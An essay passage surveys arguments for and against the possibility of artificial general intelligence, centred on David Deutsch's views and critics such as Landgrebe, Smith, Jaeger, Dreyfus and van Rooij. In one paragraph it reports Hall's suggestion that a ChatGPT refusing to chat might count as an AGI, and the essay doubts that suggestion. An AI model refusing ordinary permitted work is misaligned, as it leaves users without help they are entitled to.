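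Deutsch does not appear to have commented on the proof. It meets the condition he set, so by his own standard he was wrong about these systems. He could reply that a person guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, as Alpöge describes in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and this reply has some force. He could also reply that a proof has a fixed standard of success, unlike an explanation of dark matter. That reply is harder for him to use, because the conjecture already had an exact statement when he chose it as his test.

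Deutsch has also accepted a different test. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke on stage in Berlin with Deutsch, who joined by video from Oxford, according to telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite quantum physics with Einstein's account of gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so (Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*). The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing if the system could also explain why it chose the problem.

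This fits his view of tests, since nobody could write down the correct theory beforehand and people would have to judge the explanation on its merits. He told Altman that people recognise one another as general intelligences through their stories, and above all through how they choose what to care about. But a language model can write a convincing account of its motives whether or not it is true, so a judge would also need evidence of what the system did and who had suggested the problem.

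### How followers extend the argument

Some of Deutsch's admirers make stronger claims than he does. In one of the interviews, Hall told Deutsch that a journalist had credited him with saying that Popper *proves* AI can't be superintelligent. Deutsch denied saying it and added that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is.

Naval wants to reject the idea that creativity is recombination, but Deutsch objects only to the claim that it is *just* recombination. People do combine old ideas, in the sense that a skyscraper is made of atoms, but their ancestors who banged rocks together did not already have the idea of a skyscraper. So the argument that language models can't be creative because they recombine what people have written isn't quite Deutsch's. To conclude that they can't be creative, he would have to show that they produce nothing new.

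Hall emphasises disobedience. He suggested that a future ChatGPT that refused to chat might well be an AGI, and that OpenAI would throw it away as a failure. Deutsch replied only by asking how anyone could test it. Developers already train language models to refuse many requests, so a refusal is little evidence of AGI unless the reasons for it are the system's own.

*AGI isn't close*, an essay for a competition on AI forecasts, objects that the competition assumed a Bayesian theory of knowledge from the start. The objection applies Deutsch's epistemology fairly, but the essay's title is a forecast that doesn't follow from his argument. He has said he sees no sign that AGI is imminent, which is different from saying it is far away. *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks": A Decade Later*, a podcast episode whose host took a degree in AI because of Deutsch's essay, treats how much of the argument still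 holds as an open question.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies Deutsch's ideas to the danger from AI. Its author believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, and now thinks that fear depends on mistakes about knowledge, prediction and personhood. Deutsch rejects the idea that AGIs would be uniquely dangerous, but his argument does not show that programs that are not people are safe. A system that understood nothing could still help someone attack a power grid, or cause harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

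## The view that no computer program can be generally intelligent

Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible because a general-purpose computer can simulate anything a brain does. Some philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists think that no program will ever be generally intelligent, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some predict that programs will never do what people can do, and a capable enough machine would prove them wrong. Others make a claim about what a program is. They can accept that a program might run a company well and still deny that it understands or wants anything, so its achievements would be only indirect evidence against their view.

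### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that mathematics rules out AGI. They think nobody could even engineer a machine that rivals the mental abilities of a crow, according to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). Their argument, as Rapaport (2023) sets it out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, has four main steps:

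1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the brain and nervous system in software.
3. That requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. *LLMs and practical knowledge* (Smith, 2024) classes organisms, families, the stock market and the earth's climate as complex systems, but not the solar system, a car or a nuclear power station in normal operation. The Chernobyl power station became complex once its reactor had surged out of control. A complex system's behaviour can depend on its whole history and doesn't settle into a regular statistical pattern. A machine-learning model predicts well only if its training data are representative of the cases it is later used on, and Smith argues that nobody can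 collect representative data about a complex system, however much they record.

Smith counts every conversation as a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith's book gives the example of how long to pause before replying. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland repeats this example in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024). The right pause depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, how upset they are, their social standing, and whether one of them has just glanced at a phone.

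William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, points out that "nobody can model this" can mean either that no known mathematics is good enough or that no possible mathematics could be. AGI is impossible only if the second is true, and Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second. They compare their claim to Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. (If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that ran the first on the second's own code and then did the opposite of what the first predicted.) But they offer no proof of that kind. Rapaport shows that most of their evidence concerns the failure of "existing" or "known" types of model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will invent new types, but they dismiss the chance of a big enough advance largely on the authority of two physicists,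 Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model. People manage in a complicated world with partial knowledge, and they too miss puns and misjudge emergencies. A self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver, which is a much lower standard than never crashing. Since there is no standard brain to copy, a machine would only have to fall within the range of human ability.

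Landgrebe and Smith reply that approximate models also fail, because their errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasting suggests that this matters less than they think. Small errors in the starting data grow until a forecast for a particular day a month ahead is nearly worthless, but forecasts for the next few days are useful, and the same program can keep producing realistic weather for as long as it runs. A machine that talks needs something like this last ability, because it only has to say something sensible, not predict what a particular person would have said next.

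Their argument is about performance, so what AI systems do is relevant to it. In November 2024 Smith wrote that nothing in the argument had changed since ChatGPT appeared. He listed tasks at which he believed narrow AI would never have any success, including managing a company, settling a dispute and anything that involves creativity. He also predicted that AI models built to advance research would fail at the parts of science that depend on personal skill. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with such a broad claim about creativity, though they come from mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Smith was thinking more of a scientist who notices that two streams of data don't quite match.

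Language is a bigger problem for the argument. The book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. But in 2024 Smith listed "language production and interpretation" among the few tasks for which narrow AI had already shown the required ability. Unless he meant something much less than mastery, the two claims imply that AGI already exists. Developers also achieved this ability without following step 2, since a language model doesn't emulate a brain.

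### Goals of one's own

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular mental tasks. But he denies that they will ever be agents, and he thinks general intelligence requires agency.

He starts from a list of seven abilities that make up general intelligence, which he takes from Herbert Roitblat:

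- reasoning;
- solving problems;
- learning;
- using common sense;
- setting and adjusting one's own goals;
- dealing with ambiguous and badly defined situations;
- finding new ways to represent what one knows.

Jaeger thinks only the first three can be formalized, and learning only in part. AI research can therefore make progress on those three but will keep failing at the rest.

Jaeger's main argument is that a program, unlike a living cell, has no goals of its own. A cell makes its own proteins, fats and genetic material, keeps its interior in a state where they fold and fit together correctly, and maintains that state by controlling what passes through its membrane. Biologists call this self-manufacture *autopoiesis*. It gives the cell a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to go on existing. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, even though it has no thoughts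 or intentions. A program always works towards something that people specified, and Jaeger applies this even to language models, whose builders gave them the very general task of finding patterns in text in order to continue it.

Two further differences between organisms and computers support the argument. In an organism, the instructions and the material that carries them out are inseparable, whereas engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines. For this reason, Jaeger doesn't think putting a program into a robot would make it an agent. Organisms also live in what he calls a *large world*, where information is scarce and often misleading and they must first work out what the problem is, while a program operates in a *small world* of explicit, well-defined data. If anyone does create AGI, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

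The closest thing to a published reply is Rapaport's answer to a similar passage in Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that machines are not alive and that nobody could engineer life. Rapaport compares "machines are not alive" to "birds fly", which is roughly right but has many exceptions. In Turing's day, people more or less defined machines as things that don't think, but this proved nothing about what machines could do. Rapaport also argues that an emulation is sometimes the real thing. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add. He thinks emulated cognition would likewise be real cognition, while Jaeger would say that simulated agency, like the simulated storm, is not the real thing.

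The claim that an agent's goals must not come from outside has a further difficulty. Natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to seek food, by removing bacteria that lacked it. If that goal can still belong to the bacterium, Jaeger needs another reason why a goal produced by training can't belong to a program. His answer is that the bacterium has something at stake, since it stops existing if it fails. No current AI system has a stake of this kind, and that may matter a great deal for whether a machine could have interests. It is less clear why it should matter for intelligence. An accountant can work intelligently towards goals that clients set.

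Jaeger's central claim is about what kind of thing a program is, so the achievements of 2026 are hardly evidence against it. Even if a system met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, he could still call it mimicry. Some of his supporting claims are easier to challenge. He wrote that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity, but language models have long been able to resolve the ambiguous pronouns in Winograd schemas. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the unstated goals of the games in ARC-AGI-3. He could reply that a simple game is a very small world and that someone else had set those goals.

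### Bodies, childhoods and culture

The oldest of these arguments came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had studied Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, then an important centre of AI research, hired him as a consultant. His 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", compared the field to alchemy. The leaders of RAND's AI project thought the report was nonsense and should not be published. After its release, it became RAND's most requested report, according to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020). Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

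Dreyfus argued that people understand things by dealing with them. People know what a hammer or a chair is because they grew up around others who use them. Much of this knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and stays upright by following a series of slight curves. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it wouldn't make them better at cycling. Dreyfus concluded that a computer, which has no body, childhood or culture, could not acquire such knowledge, because programmers can't write down rules that nobody can state.

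This was a good criticism of the AI of its time. With his brother Stuart, Dreyfus argued that expert systems, programs built from rules dictated by specialists, could not capture real expertise, because experts who try to state their rules fall back on a less skilled way of working. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, reply that the criticism applies only to rule-based systems that don't learn. Fjelland concedes that a computer can handle a kind of tacit knowledge, but only in an idealised world that consists of numbers. Expert Go players often can't say why a position is good, yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples and beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

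Fjelland revives Dreyfus's conclusion with an argument about cause and effect. In London around 1850, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 households among the customers of one water company and 37 among those of another. These figures suggested that the water was to blame but did not prove it, since the two groups might have differed in other ways. The physician John Snow closed a pump he suspected, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland argues that people learn about causes by changing one thing to see what happens to another, and that computers can't do this because they "are not in the world".

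That may have been a fair description of the programs of 2020, most of which learned from fixed collections of data. It doesn't fit an AI agent that changes one line of a program, runs it again and compares the results. This is an intervention in Snow's sense, although inside a computer. Robots can also intervene in the physical world, though not yet very skilfully.

Fjelland also predicted that computers would not pass the Turing test, reasoning that passing requires understanding and that understanding requires being in the world. He had tried Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a yearly contest for the most human-like program five times. When he asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands, it called the question dumb but couldn't explain why, which he thought any child could do. But GPT-4.5 passed in the 2025 test that Chen and colleagues cite. If that result stands, at least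 one step in his reasoning is wrong.

His supporters would give up the idea that passing requires understanding. Rapaport (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that some people accept that language models have passed the test but still deny that the models are intelligent. They often cite John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in it by following a rulebook. This keeps the argument as a claim about minds but drops its clearest prediction about performance.

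One of Fjelland's own examples shows how much people can understand through text. In the example, which comes from the writer Theodore Roszak, a skilled psychiatrist treats patients who have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a conviction that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. They all get worse despite his efforts. Roszak then reveals that the office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners. Fjelland concludes that only someone who shares our world can understand the patients. But one sentence changes the reader's understanding, and few readers have any experience of a concentration camp. Fjelland admits that people understand lives unlike their own only to some degree. If understanding comes in degrees, a system that knows the world mostly through text might have some of it.

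Dreyfus's argument has held up best on skilled physical work. Smith quotes a list of tasks that Gary Marcus bet AI could not do by the end of 2025, including riding a mountain bike along forest trails, looking after children safely in an unfamiliar house and caring for a frail old person. No present robot comes close to doing all of these as well as an ordinary adult, but that doesn't show that no robot ever could. If intelligence requires a body and an upbringing, someone could try to give a machine both, and Turing suggested in 1950 that people might educate a machine like a child. Dreyfus's argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt that text alone is enough than to think that no program could ever be intelligent.

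### A theorem about learning from data

The most recent argument is a mathematical proof. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking may be a form of computation and that a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. It argues that nobody can find such a program by machine learning, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

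They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can observe as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She wants a program that behaves in a roughly human way:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* ones and zeros.
- A(*s*) is what her program A does in that situation. The program must fit in the memory she has.
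- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*.
- |B_s| ÷ |B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which her program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 ÷ *n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a human might show 50 of them in any given situation, so that random choice succeeds 5% of the time. If each situation is described in 100 bits and the margin is 1 ÷ *n*², a success rate of 5.01% is enough, and Dr Ingenia needs only a modest chance of finding such a program. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

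According to what van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem, even this task is *intractable*, which means that no method can always complete it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2^*n*, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, is about 10^30. Like most results of this type, the theorem depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

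The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of ones and zeros, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no program of that length can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

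1. Suppose a fast learning method for Dr Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and run it several times.
3. Test each program it produces on new strings, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they are not.

This procedure would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so the supposed learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that nobody could assemble a mind from separately learned parts, since that would also be a fast way to learn the whole.

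*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the flaw is in step 2. The learning method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's strings and labels may have nothing to do with that, so a method could be excellent at learning how people behave and useless on the puzzle. The proof works only if the method must succeed on every source of data that a computer can sample quickly. It then shows that no single method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

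Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. By the same reasoning, no program could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Problems that are hard in general often have easy special cases. For example, checking whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard, but it is easy if each condition involves only two statements. To show that human behaviour is a hard case, someone would have to describe its structure mathematically, and nobody has done that.

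That structure matters because every learning method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to images. Children also seem to start with helpful biases, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years from limited experience. If evolution could supply a suitable bias, the theorem gives no reason to think engineers can't.

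Guerzhoy considers one way to defend the proof. With pen and paper, people can follow almost any procedure, including encryption, and no learner could predict an encrypted message without the key. But if the data include the steps people wrote down, the task may become much easier. If someone deliberately leaves out the key, the learner's failure isn't very interesting, because a human observer would fail too. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof doesn't show AGI through learning to be impossible, and does not claim to have shown that it is possible.

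This objection seems decisive against the theorem as an argument about AGI. Even a repaired version might not apply to the definitions that most forecasters use. Dr Ingenia's program has to do what people would do, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's panel asks whether a system does professional work well. A machine that proves theorems in a way no mathematician would meets the panel's standard but might fail Dr Ingenia's.

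Van Rooij and colleagues make a claim about behaviour, so the behaviour of current systems is evidence against it. Language models choose replies that a person might give far more often than random choice would, and the theorem requires no more than that. They reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests do reveal large differences from people, such as GPT-5's inability to store new memories, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still beat chance by a wide margin.

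## Can general intelligence be built before it is understood?

No argument so far rules out AGI, but Deutsch claims that nobody can build it without a theory of knowledge. His claim depends on the premise that builders must understand an ability before they can produce it, and people have produced many things they did not understand.

Deutsch's premise that general intelligence must be understood before it can be built is false as a matter of logic. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI*, an essay by a follower of Popper, accepts that the conceptually simplest way to build an AGI is to simulate a human brain neuron by neuron. The builders would have to understand neurons, but not how the whole brain thinks. In practice this is far off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86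 billion. Deutsch therefore needs a more practical premise, that no method is likely to work in a reasonable time unless its users have a theory of general intelligence.

### Evolution had no theory

Professor Eiben, whose project is to build a habitat in which robots evolve, told Emil Rijcken that if evolution can create intelligence, artificial evolution can create artificial intelligence. Human minds did evolve without anyone understanding how to build them. But this took about four billion years, and only one of the millions of species now alive does science. The fact that it happened on Earth also doesn't show that it was likely, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it happened.

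Deutsch's best reply is that an experimenter might select for the wrong trait. He thinks creativity spread because it helped people copy their elders' complicated skills, in cultures that suppressed anything new, and not because innovation was useful, as many people assume. If early humans had used creativity to innovate, he argues, each innovation would have made others possible and progress would soon have been rapid. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. If so, it would be a mistake to reward programs for inventiveness, and rewarding imitation might produce thinking beings trapped in a static culture. He adds that a successful experiment would be the most immoral in history, because of the suffering it would cause along the way.

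The moral objection is serious, but it is no reason to expect failure. Deutsch's history of creativity also counts against his own conclusion. On his account, evolution produced the ability to explain while selecting for good copying, and pre-training also rewards a language model for good copying. He even thinks such copying requires understanding. He could reply that an apprentice sees someone make fire only a few times and has to guess why the groove in the wood matters, while a model that has read a million descriptions could learn from statistics alone which details matter. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the issue an empirical question about how well models do when examples are scarce.

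### What a training goal could reward

Like evolution, training finds programs that nobody wrote, but it searches faster. No programmer specified how GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of an unfamiliar game. So being unable to list an AGI's correct outputs in advance does not prevent developers from training one, provided they can score its attempts.

Deutsch replies that developers will have to give up training towards a testable objective, because the search for understanding has no fixed objective. Scoring a model on accurate prediction is not enough to reward explanation. A model trained on the positions of the planets up to 1914 could remove nearly all its error on Mercury by adding a small correction to Newton's theory, which would leave almost no error to push it towards the idea of curved space. Developers could also test the model on situations unlike its training data, such as starlight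 passing close to the sun, where the correction is useless. But checking even that one answer would be slow, because somebody would first have to go on an expedition to measure the starlight during an eclipse.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) develops Deutsch's and Popper's ideas into a more technical argument that theory, not data, is what limits progress towards AGI. Part of the argument concerns cause and effect. Suppose half the people in a town drink coffee in the evening, and 30% of them sleep badly, compared with 10% of the others. Coffee may be spoiling their sleep, or bad sleepers may be drinking coffee because they are tired. If the town banned coffee, bad sleep would fall from 20% to 10% in the first case and stay at 20% in the second. The records fit both explanations equally well, so no amount of similar data will show which is right.

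This limits passive observation but, as in Fjelland's cholera example, it does not limit an agent that can run experiments. Even a model that only reads has read the results of many experiments people have run.

Thomas also argues that training can't give a model new kinds of hypotheses, because the network's design, its vocabulary and the length of text it can take in fix a family of possible models, and training only moves between members of that family. He compares this to a pocket calculator, whose circuits fix what it can work out. The comparison seems weak for an agent that can write programs, run them and store the results. Thomas counts external memory as a change to the family, but developers have already made that change. Deutsch's own premise about universal computers implies that a machine with a fixed design can run any program if it has enough memory. The remaining difficulty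 is finding a good hypothesis among all those the machine could express.

Developers could also ask people to score explanations. If a judge spent ten minutes on each, a million judgements would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work, which a large company could easily afford. But judges may reward explanations that sound convincing over those that are right. Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen what a model already produces now and then, so it would not help a model that never came close to a good explanation.

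Deutsch is right that no known score rewards explanation directly, but he would also have to show that an indirect reward can't work. Evolution is a counterexample, since it selected for surviving offspring and still produced people who explain things.

### Goertzel's reply

Deutsch treated sixty years without progress as a sign that researchers misunderstood knowledge. In a 2012 reply to Deutsch's essay, Ben Goertzel gave more ordinary reasons: computers had been too weak, and researchers had not yet learned how to combine the parts of a mind, such as memory, perception and reasoning, so that they support one another.

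On hardware, Deutsch can answer that a slow AGI would still be an AGI. Given the right program and enough memory, a computer from 2012 could run it, even if each sentence took a year. This is true for someone who already has the program, but searching for it by training takes an enormous number of calculations. Training AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, or about six days on two graphics chips. A training run of 10^26 operations, about the scale of the largest recent ones, would have taken those two chips more than three million years.

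Deutsch replies that combining more and more predetermined functions won't eventually produce generality. Without a theory, nobody knows which parts are missing or how they should fit together. Since 2012, developers have avoided much of this problem by training one network to translate, program and converse, instead of joining a separate program for each task. But they still add lasting memory from outside the network, and it works much less well than human memory, which is the kind of difficulty Goertzel described.

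The failures before 2012 are therefore weak evidence that a theory was missing. Researchers with such weak computers would probably have failed either way.

### Solomonoff induction

Some defenders of induction say that a theory of how to learn anything already exists. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. In his theory, every program that could have produced the data so far gets a weight, which halves with every extra bit of length. Suppose the data are 01010101. A 10-bit program that repeats "01" forever predicts that the next digit is 0. An 18-bit program that prints those eight digits and then only ones predicts 1. The shorter program has 2^8 = 256 times the weight, so if these were the only two candidates, the probability of a 0 would be 256 ÷ 257, or 99.6%. If the next digit turned out to be 1, the shorter program would be ruled out and only the longer one would remain.

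Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a limit on the method's total error. Error is again the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to what happened, but now in base 2. If the 10-bit program is always right, the total error never exceeds 10 bits, however long the sequence. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, writes that one could well consider sequence prediction solved if Solomonoff's method were computable.

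Popperians answer that the method presupposes the hypotheses it ranks. Defenders can correctly reply that the list includes every pattern a computer could produce, but the right entry is as hard to find as *On the Origin of Species* among all possible books. Someone also has to decide what to observe and how to turn it into ones and zeros before the method can start. A program that predicts the next digit also need not explain anything in Deutsch's sense.

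The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a deeper obstacle in 1963. For any computable method of prediction, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s that defeats it by always choosing the digit to which the method gives the lower probability. If the method gives the next digit a 70% chance of being 1, for example, the next digit is 0. A computer can produce this sequence by running the method, yet the method never learns the pattern. So no program can learn every pattern that a program can produce. Solomonoff's method avoids this limit only because no program can carry it out.

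Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually suggest approximating it. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who does so must decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable method, which lacks the guarantee. Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), adds that this defence conflicts with another common one. The length of a program depends on the language, so different languages give different predictions. Defenders reply that the differences disappear in the long run, but this holds only for the uncomputable version, and its computable approximations may never agree.

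Researchers also disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the idea, while some of the work it cites supports it. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because Sterkenburg shows that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of programming language.

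Putnam's result does not make AGI impossible. If brains are computable, people can't learn every pattern either. It does mean that every real learner needs an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others. Neither Popper's account nor Solomonoff's specifies this bias. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) objects that a Popperian still has to say which hypotheses to adopt, since any situation allows a huge number of them. Deutsch would agree, because explaining how to choose them is a large part of the theory he says is missing.

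Developers use biases that they only partly understand. Sterkenburg discusses a study by Mingard and colleagues, which found that networks with randomly chosen weights are much more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. This bias, which nobody set out to create, may help to explain why trained networks cope so well with new data. Sterkenburg thinks the finding can only be the start of an explanation, because researchers still have to work out which kinds of data the bias suits. But networks were useful long before this finding, so at least some learning methods can work before people understand why.

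Legg's paper suggests that general intelligence may never have a complete theory, even after it is built. It proves that computable methods able to learn a very wide range of sequences exist, but that they must be highly complex. Above a moderate level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that a particular method can learn such a wide range. The result is about prediction, so it doesn't settle whether there is a short, elegant theory of how explanations are created, as Deutsch hopes.

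### Negarestani on induction alone

In an essay for the journal Glass Bead, the philosopher Reza Negarestani criticises AGI researchers who equate general intelligence with induction, especially those who equate induction with compressing data. He applies several old problems to their machines, including one from Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone observes it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first observed from 2050 onwards.

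"Green" looks simpler because our language has a word for it. In a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (the reverse), a speaker would have to define "green" by mentioning 2050. Preferring the shorter description therefore doesn't settle the matter, since which one is shorter depends on the language. Negarestani also calls the usual defence of simplicity circular. Solomonoff's predictors rely on the assumption that the data follow a computable pattern, and so does the proof that they are reliable.

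He doesn't side with Popper, however. Both hypotheses about emeralds will survive every test until 2050, so eliminating refuted guesses can't separate them before then. Deutsch has a good answer: ask for an explanation. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium absorb some colours of light and let green through. Anyone who believes in grue emeralds has to explain why chromium, or light, would behave differently in stones that nobody had looked at by 2050.

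Negarestani wants a model of mind that combines induction with deduction and *abduction*, which means inferring a possible explanation from what one observes. He thinks this would also avoid a problem that Gödel's theorem poses for a purely inductive machine, which could never prove certain truths about its own workings. That seems wrong, because the theorem applies to any consistent program that can do enough arithmetic, however many kinds of reasoning it combines. The rest of his critique is strong against Solomonoff's method and AIXI, which builds on it. It applies less to current agents, which guess, run experiments and use programs that check proofs, and whose developers don't have to believe that induction alone is enough.

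### Steam engines and atomic bombs

Engineers have often built things before scientists could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how much work heat can do in 1824, and physicists established the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Before Carnot's theory, John Smeaton had nearly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design by testing one change after another, and James Watt had improved it much further.

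The theory behind the atomic bomb came before the bomb itself. Chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and physicists explained the result within weeks. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of one rare form of uranium might be enough for a bomb. Their figure was much too low, but it helped convince the British government that a bomb was feasible. The rare form makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and no one would have built huge factories to separate it without a theory that predicted how it would behave.

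The two cases differ in whether partial success is visible. A slightly better steam engine burns slightly less coal, so an engineer can keep whatever works. Half the necessary uranium doesn't produce half an explosion, so tinkering would have given no sign of progress until the end. (Newcomen wasn't working in ignorance either. People already knew that air has weight and that steam leaves a partial vacuum when it condenses.)

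Under the definitions most forecasters use, AGI resembles the steam engine because models improve gradually, the gains are measurable, and customers pay for them along the way. Deutsch's AGI looks more like the bomb, since he thinks a program either can create explanations or can't. If he is right, developers might learn nothing from better scores about how close they are.

But even a sudden change can follow from gradual work. *The Beginning of Infinity* has a chapter on what Deutsch calls the jump to universality, in which people improve a system for some limited purpose and it suddenly becomes able to do everything of its kind. In one of his examples, scribes who used a sign for each word had to invent a sign for every new word. Once people used signs for sounds, they could write any word in the language, including words that did not exist yet. Deutsch notes that people rarely aimed at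 this universality. Creativity may be a far harder case, as he could argue, but his examples show that people can reach an all-or-nothing ability by improving something that lacks it. The bomb is therefore not the only model for AGI, even on his definition.

### What builders without a theory would not know

Deutsch's claim that nobody can build AGI without a theory of knowledge is too strong. He has shown that such a theory would help and that existing training goals might miss what matters, but not that every other route fails. A weaker version of his argument is much harder to answer, namely that people who build an AGI without understanding it may not be able to tell what they have built.

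The reaction to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that Deutsch is wrong to expect people to recognise an AGI when they see one. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who insisted, less than a week after the news, that AI is incapable of genuine creativity. As evidence, the researcher said that no AI had independently come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts. He may be right about his colleague, but the demand is not entirely new. The quantum-gravity test that Sam Altman proposed in 2025, and that Deutsch accepted, already required a machine to explain why it picked its problem. Two informed people can disagree about whether an achievement took creativity, and without a theory neither can point to a mechanism whose presence would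 settle the matter.

Builders would also struggle to predict what their system might do next. Steam engines worked for more than a century before thermodynamics, but their boilers often exploded, and Watt could not have calculated how much better the engines could get. Carnot's theory, in its modern form, shows that an engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C can turn at most about 16% of the heat into work. Watt's engines managed perhaps 3%. AI developers know of no comparable limit for general intelligence, so when a model stops improving, they can't tell whether it needs more training or a new idea.

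A theory would not remove all of this uncertainty. Deutsch thinks that even builders who completely understood creativity could not prove from an AGI's starting state what it will never think, and that they could find out only by running it.

Ignorance of how general intelligence works would do the most practical harm if Deutsch is right that an AGI would be a person. Builders with a theory of creativity could check whether their program worked as the theory describes. Without one, a company might sell or delete a person, thinking it was an ordinary program, or give legal rights to a program that only imitates people well.

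## Do AI systems already create new knowledge?

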